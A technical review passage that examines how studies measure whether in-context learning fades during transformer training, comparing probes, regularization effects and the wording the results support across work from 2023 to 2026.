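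All these tests are harder to interpret if a model favors any label that appears in the prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, measured this tendency in six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main test, the models read short descriptions of animals and had to answer "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

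Eight identical labels are also good evidence for the rule "always answer cat", which could explain this result. Liu therefore gave each example one of five nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb") at random, so the prompts contained no rule to learn. Across four models, the five labels still received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%.

The models may still have recognized the dog. When Liu read the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B as if they were the output, those layers gave the right answer almost every time, even with eight "cat" labels in the prompt, but later layers replaced that answer.

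Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers. A test with four animals suggests that models keep to this list less strictly when the labels are real words. The examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", but two of the three models still answered "dog" for 44% and 46% of the dogs, and the third did so for 1%. With balanced labels, all three reached at least 78%.

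In terms of the earlier scoring formula, these models add a large bonus to every label in the prompt. With nonsense labels, a model can therefore put most of its probability on "foo" and "bar" without learning which is which, so only the choice between them is evidence of ICL. With flipped labels, a model that picks at random from the labels shown scores 50%, as if it had half overcome their usual meaning. A model that chooses between them by their usual meanings, the counterpart of CIWL, always gives the original label, as pure recall would.

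*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) leaves the correct label out of the examples for tasks with few possible labels, because a model might otherwise succeed by repeating a label from the prompt. The control prevents this, but Liu's results show that it can also suppress answers the model would otherwise get right, so a low score is as hard to interpret as a low score on the no-match probe.

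A better control, used by Gao and Gao, keeps the same labels in the prompt and changes only which class each one belongs to. They add the margins from the natural and flipped versions, which cancels out a general preference for the labels shown or for one of the two words, so what remains depends on the examples. The order of the examples also needs to be balanced. In Liu's experiments, adding one correctly labelled example just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but adding it at the start of the prompt had no effect.

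## How the choice of probe shapes claims that in-context learning has disappeared

The best-known evidence that ICL can disappear comes from 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 Omniglot characters with fixed labels, and every sequence was bursty. Their longest runs lasted 50 million steps. Accuracy on the new-label probe rose to a peak and then fell. Meanwhile, the training loss kept decreasing, the network got 100% of training sequences right, and the no-match score slowly rose. A second run with different random starting weights showed the same pattern.

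Chan and colleagues stopped their original 2022 experiments after about 500,000 steps. In the all-bursty condition, the new-label score had not yet peaked by then, so ICL looked stable. They did see ICL fade when some sequences were non-bursty, and described this as networks losing an initial bias towards ICL. ICL can't solve non-bursty sequences, so that fading was less surprising than the decline in the 2023 experiment, where ICL was enough to solve every training sequence.

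Singh and colleagues found the same decline in many other settings. ICL peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in the 12-layer one but declined at a similar rate. More drawings per class made the decline steeper, while more classes made it gentler. When class frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1, ICL peaked much later and then declined slowly, and with an exponent of 2 it never appeared.

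They also replaced the drawings with the input vectors of tokens from four LLaMA models, grouping similar vectors into classes. One class contained forms of "supply" and "provide". With 3,200 classes of five tokens each, ICL emerged from only some sets of starting weights, and it later faded in every run where it emerged.

### The effect of regularization

Singh and colleagues then added L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights by adding their squares to the loss. As they increased the penalty, the new-label score fell less after its peak, until it no longer fell at all within the training time they tested. The no-match score rose and then fell instead. They concluded that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the circuit for recall.

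Above a penalty strength of 0.0001, ICL faded again but the no-match score stayed at zero, so pure recall can't have replaced ICL in these networks. Either CIWL replaced it, or the penalty left the networks unable to do the task properly. Training accuracy would distinguish the two.

### The argument from a falling score to a lost ability

A falling curve on the new-label probe doesn't by itself establish that ICL has gone. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

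1. The new-label score fell.
2. A network that still had ICL would pass the probe.
3. Nothing else explains the fall.
4. Therefore, the network no longer has ICL.

A model can fail the probe even when its matching circuit still works, for example because the encoder doesn't supply usable vectors or because something interferes with the circuit's output. Researchers therefore have to rule out other explanations before concluding that the circuit has disappeared.

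The network might have lost only its preference for matching, so that it follows its stored labels even though it can still match. That could explain a falling swapped-label score, but the 2023 curves come from the new-label probe with restricted scoring, which leaves the stored label out of the comparison.

The 2023 result could come from a network that matches unfamiliar characters well but has a gate that selects memory for familiar ones. The test apparently used only characters seen in training, so it can't rule this out.

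A network might keep matching the inputs it often receives but lose the ability to match others. Anand and colleagues found this kind of change in networks that failed on random vectors but still used the context for trained words. This is an unlikely explanation for a drop in accuracy on trained characters, because the images and the labels 0 and 1 had all appeared in training and only their pairing was new. It is a serious possibility for a drop on held-out characters.

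ICL can fade even when the encoder doesn't change. It faded in the two-layer network of 2025, whose encoder stayed frozen throughout training. The 2023 networks trained their image encoder along with the transformer, so changes in the encoder could have contributed to the decline there by making the vectors harder to match over millions of steps.

The risk is greater with held-out characters, because training doesn't reward the encoder for telling them apart. Comparing the encoder's vectors at different points in training would help check this. If two held-out characters became harder to tell apart as the score fell, the encoder would be a likely cause.

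The 2022 runs ended before in-context learning peaked, so they couldn't have shown its decline. A run that ends during a temporary dip can also mislead, by making the loss look permanent.

### How long is long enough?

The number of training steps does not reliably show how far a network has progressed. After 500,000 steps with 32 sequences each, every drawing in the standard 1,600-class setup has been the query about 500 times, and the 12-layer network has not yet reached its peak. In the main two-layer run of 2025, CIWL had largely replaced ICL by the time each drawing had been the query about 78 times. The two experiments used different networks, numbers of classes and learning rates, so the same amount of training can bring them to different stages.

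The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also matters. In 2023, Singh and colleagues raised it for the first 4,000 steps and then reduced it in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. It fell to about 1/11 of its maximum by step 500,000 and about 1/112 by step 50 million. The sum of the learning rates over a run grows roughly with √t, so a run with 100 times as many steps has only about ten times the total. A network may therefore still be changing very slowly when its curve looks flat late in training, including in the regularized runs where ICL seemed to persist.

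To measure how regularization affected the time until ICL declined, Nguyen and Reddy varied the penalty on the attention layer and recorded when accuracy on novel items fell to 90% after reaching 99%. Accuracy fell to 90% sooner with a stronger penalty. With some weaker penalties, the network acquired ICL, but its accuracy didn't fall to 90% before the run ended.

The theory explains why in-context learning (ICL) can take so long to fade. Once the context circuit works, it removes most of the error that drives memorization, which slows by a factor of about e^(−w), where w is the circuit's strength. At w = 5, memorization is about 150 times slower, so the network can look stable for a long time although memorization continues. Under the theory, any penalty on w eventually makes ICL fade if the network memorizes well enough, so a run without a visible decline may be too short.

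A fall to 90% is also mild transience, since chance on this task is 50% and a network at 90% still has strong ICL. The measurement shows when the decline began, not when ICL disappeared.

### What replaced ICL

In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that in-context learning (ICL) gave way to in-weights learning (IWL). In 2025, after adding the label-present probe to their main measurements, they called the strategy that replaced ICL context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

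This changes what "disappeared" can mean. The 2023 description suggests that the network stops using the context and answers from its weights. At the end of training, the 2025 network no longer used the pairing of images with labels, but it still copied its answer from the context.

This network might not have lost ICL under a broader definition. Many language-model researchers measure ICL by how much the context lowers a model's loss. Kapl and colleagues, for example, compare a language model's average loss around the 50th token of a text with its loss around the 500th. A similar comparison would show a large benefit from context in the 2025 network, since supplying the right label raised its accuracy from near zero to near 100%. CIWL would therefore count as ICL under the loss-based measure, even though it fails the new-label probe.

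The loss-based measure can also fall without any loss of ability. Kapl and colleagues found that it declined during training in all their language models, while accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks improved. It declined because predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones. Suppose the loss at token 50 falls from 4.0 to 3.2 and the loss at token 500 falls from 3.0 to 2.5. The model has improved at both positions, but the difference between the two losses has dropped from 1.0 to 0.7. Someone who treated this difference as the amount of ICL would conclude that the model was losing ICL.

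Whether a network seems to have lost in-context learning can also depend on the probe. In the short 2023 trial with 12,800 classes, only the swapped-label probe showed a decline, but both probes gave accurate results for what they measured.

### Making ICL last

If ICL fades because CIWL can reach a lower loss, removing that advantage should make ICL last. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that attention never matches the query to the context perfectly, so memory can still lower the loss after accuracy reaches 100%. In 2025, Singh and colleagues identified a likely source of this imperfection. ICL compares the query with another person's drawing, which varies, while CIWL compares it with a label, which is always the same.

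They therefore trained a network on sequences in which the matching context image was the same drawing as the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so the network had the same associations to memorize, and only matching became easier. The swapped-label score rose to 1 and stayed there.

The same change worked in a 12-layer network with MLP layers and eight context pairs. All three context images of the query's class were copies of the query, and the swapped-label score again approached 1 and showed no sign of falling later. The contrast with ordinary training is weaker at this size, because ICL in the comparison run had only partly faded when training ended.

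A network can get a swapped-label score of 1 only if it can match the query to an example in context and this matching overrides the labels it has memorized. These runs are therefore good evidence that ICL can remain the dominant strategy even when training would also allow CIWL.

They may still involve a narrower form of ICL. A network trained on exact copies could learn to detect identical images without learning that two people's drawings show the same character. The paper doesn't specify whether the test sequences also used exact copies. If they did, a test with different drawings would show how general the surviving ability was.

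However, exact copies don't guarantee that ICL will last. Nguyen and Reddy's task also used them, but a heavier penalty on the attention head still favored memorization.

### ICL that returns

ICL can also come back after it has faded. Singh and colleagues saw this in 2025 when they trained a two-layer network with MLP layers on five drawings per class, but they didn't explain why it happened.

At the low point of such a run, no one could tell from the scores alone that ICL was about to return. The matching circuit might have broken down completely and formed again later, or most of its parts might have survived. To find out, researchers could copy the network at the low point and briefly train the copy on sequences with reshuffled labels, which only ICL can solve. If the copy learned much faster than a new network, it had probably kept something useful. The two-layer network without MLP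 layers still had a second layer that was useful in this way after its new-label score had fallen to chance.

Because ICL can return, a claim that it has disappeared should specify the point in training. If a network's new-label score has reached chance and stayed there, it is safe to say that ICL had disappeared by the end of the run. Saying that ICL disappears permanently would be a prediction about training that nobody has carried out.

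### Shifted labels and a very short context

Bryan Chan and colleagues questioned in 2024 whether ICL must fade when in-context and in-weights strategies can both solve the task. Their ICL test shifts every label by one within a group of classes, so a class might appear with label 24 instead of 23. They trained one transformer on vectors and another on Omniglot, and always included a relevant example in the context. ICL lasted for millions of steps on the vectors. On Omniglot, it weakened after a few million steps but didn't vanish.

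The vector result is weaker evidence for lasting ICL than it seems, because the context contained only one example. A shifted test sequence looks like this:

X 24, X ?

A network can get this test and every training sequence right by copying the only label in the context. A network that used CIWL would also answer 24, because the context contains no other label. The test therefore shows that the network didn't rely on pure recall, but not that it still used matching. The vectors also contained no noise, so even a network that did compare them only had to recognize exact copies.

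The Omniglot context had two examples, of which one was relevant, as in

X 24, A 8, X ?

Here the network has to choose between 24 and 8, so copying isn't enough. But the stored label, 23, is usually missing from the context, so a network that used CIWL would be choosing between two labels that its weights don't associate with X, and it would be right about half the time. An accuracy well above 50% would show that some matching had survived, while a lower one could come from CIWL or guessing.

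In most of their other experiments, Bryan Chan and colleagues use "transient" to mean that ICL is weaker in networks trained on more examples. They trained a separate network on each dataset size, so these experiments don't track a single network losing the ability. They also tracked individual Omniglot networks over 100,000 steps, with some irrelevant contexts in the training data. These networks did acquire ICL on rare characters and then lose it, but they quickly memorized common characters and never showed ICL on them.

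One of their results doesn't fit the idea that ICL fades because recall becomes more accurate. When they added strong noise to the Omniglot images, a reference network trained only for recall never outperformed one trained only on relevant contexts, but the main network still lost ICL as the dataset grew. They called this their most surprising case, and their theory doesn't explain it.

They also tested a language model, Gemini Nano, where the individual answers are more informative than the overall verdict. They fine-tuned the model to memorize where eight people live, then told it in the prompt that each person lived in an invented city, "Kjheergg". Before fine-tuning, the model answered with the invented city every time. Afterwards, it did so for four people, gave the memorized city for two, and named some other invented place for two.

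Bryan Chan and colleagues took this as evidence that ICL can be transient in real language models. But the fine-tuned model still followed the prompt for both people whose cities it had failed to memorize, so it could still read an unfamiliar city from the context. For some of the other names, it had started to favor the memorized city over the one in the prompt. For Kaitlyn, it gave the memorized answer, Kingston, a probability of about 89% and the city in the prompt about 8%. ICL in this experiment is therefore better described as overridden for some names than as lost.

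### Do grown and looped networks retain ICL better?

Kapl and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that grown and looped networks retain ICL more strongly than an ordinary 12-layer network. They trained all the networks on fixed labels for 40 million steps, without regularization, and used only the held-out version of the new-label probe and the no-match probe. Near the end of training, the grown and looped networks scored higher on held-out characters.

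A network can end training with a higher ICL score than another and still have lost a larger share of its ICL. Suppose one network peaks at 0.90 and ends at 0.80, while another peaks at 0.75 and ends at 0.70. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the first has kept 75% of its peak advantage and the second has kept 80%. Reporting the peak and the decline from it separately would show whether growth and looping help a network acquire ICL, keep it, or both.

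The grown network began as the 4-layer network used for comparison and gained its extra layers in the first 100,000 steps. Its ICL and recall scores then stayed close to those of the 4-layer network for the rest of training. Kapl and colleagues suggest that it inherited both abilities from its shallow start. Growth may therefore avoid some disadvantage of training 12 layers from scratch, but the result doesn't show that growth protects ICL better than using fewer layers.

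A further limitation is that Kapl and colleagues tested all four runs of every network on the same ten held-out characters, which make only 45 different pairs. The error bars therefore reflect differences between runs but not the choice of characters. The shared test makes the comparison between networks fair, but ten other characters might have given a larger or smaller gap.

The image encoder was also trained with each network, so an ordinary 12-layer network that relied more on recall could have developed an encoder more specialized in the training characters. That would lower the network's score on unfamiliar characters even if its matching circuit were no weaker.

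A control experiment could show whether long training alone harms performance on held-out characters. Kapl and colleagues trained networks on reshuffled labels, which rule out memorization, but only for one million steps. If they trained for 40 million steps and the held-out score still fell, competition from stored labels couldn't be the cause. If the score stayed high, competition would be a more convincing explanation for the decline under fixed labels.

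The control can also use a task other than Omniglot. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained small transformers on a task that places a few random class vectors on a sphere and gives each labelled point the class of the nearest one. The class vectors and their labels change with every sequence, so the network has no lasting association to memorize. A decline in accuracy on new sequences from this task therefore couldn't mean that the network was relying on stored labels instead.

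### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in their training data as well as their probes, so their verdicts don't all answer the same question.

| Study | Training data | Test of ICL | Verdict | Alternative left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | All bursty, eight pairs | New labels, trained characters (implied) | ICL gives way to IWL | Matching survives for unfamiliar characters |
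| Nguyen and Reddy, 2024 | Exact copy of the query among 100 items | Novel items | ICL fades if the penalty on attention is heavier | Runs without a decline were too short |
| Bryan Chan and colleagues, 2024, vectors | One pair, always relevant | Shifted labels | ICL persists | The network copies the only label |
| Bryan Chan and colleagues, 2024, Omniglot | Two pairs, one relevant | Shifted labels | ICL weakens but remains | CIWL or guessing explains part of the remaining score |
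| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | All bursty, two pairs | New and swapped labels | ICL gives way to CIWL | Larger networks behave differently |
| Kapl and colleagues, 2026 | All bursty, eight pairs | New labels, held-out characters | Grown and looped networks retain ICL better | The encoders differ, or the peaks do |

The identical-drawing runs of 2025 are a stronger exception to the 2023 finding than either result from Bryan Chan and colleagues. Their Omniglot result is partly consistent with that finding, since ICL did weaken, and their vector result comes from a task that doesn't require matching. In the 2025 runs, the context contained a distractor, and the swapped-label probe required the network to choose between two labels.

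### Which wording the scores support

Four descriptions cover most of the patterns researchers might find after a decline. The table applies when researchers use restricted scoring and the network still gets nearly all its training sequences right.

| New-label score, trained characters | New-label score, held-out characters | Swapped-label score | Supported wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Near 0 | ICL is lost |
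| High | High | Near 0 | ICL is overridden |
| Near chance | High | Near 0 | ICL is overridden on trained characters |
| High | Near chance | Any | ICL is narrowed to familiar characters |
| Still changing, or not measured | Still changing, or not measured | Still changing, or not measured | Not yet decided |

"Lost" is the strongest of these claims and needs the most evidence. A poor encoder could also put both new-label scores near chance, so researchers should check that different characters still have distinct vectors. Evidence from inside the network helps too, and the two-layer network of 2025 is the best-supported case because its first layer had stopped supplying the images that matching needs. Even in that network, only the complete strategy was lost, since the second layer remained usable for ICL.

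For the main 2023 networks, the scores support the claim that the networks stopped using new pairings of trained characters and familiar labels. The networks plausibly lost in-context learning, but without scores on held-out characters, the results can't rule out that they kept the ability and ignored the context only for trained characters. In the 12,800-class trial, "increasingly overridden" is more accurate than "lost", because the new-label score held up while the swapped-label score fell.

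It is not yet known whether in-context learning was lost or only narrowed in the networks that Kapl and colleagues trained. A decline on held-out characters is consistent with both, and only a test on trained characters could distinguish them. Their curves do support the more modest claim that, late in training, the grown and looped networks matched unfamiliar characters better than the ordinary 12-layer network did.

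For scores between these extremes, "weakened" is the appropriate word, along with the size of the drop and the training step at which it occurred. The step matters most for networks like the one with MLP layers and five drawings per class, where "lost" would have been fair at one checkpoint and wrong at a later one.
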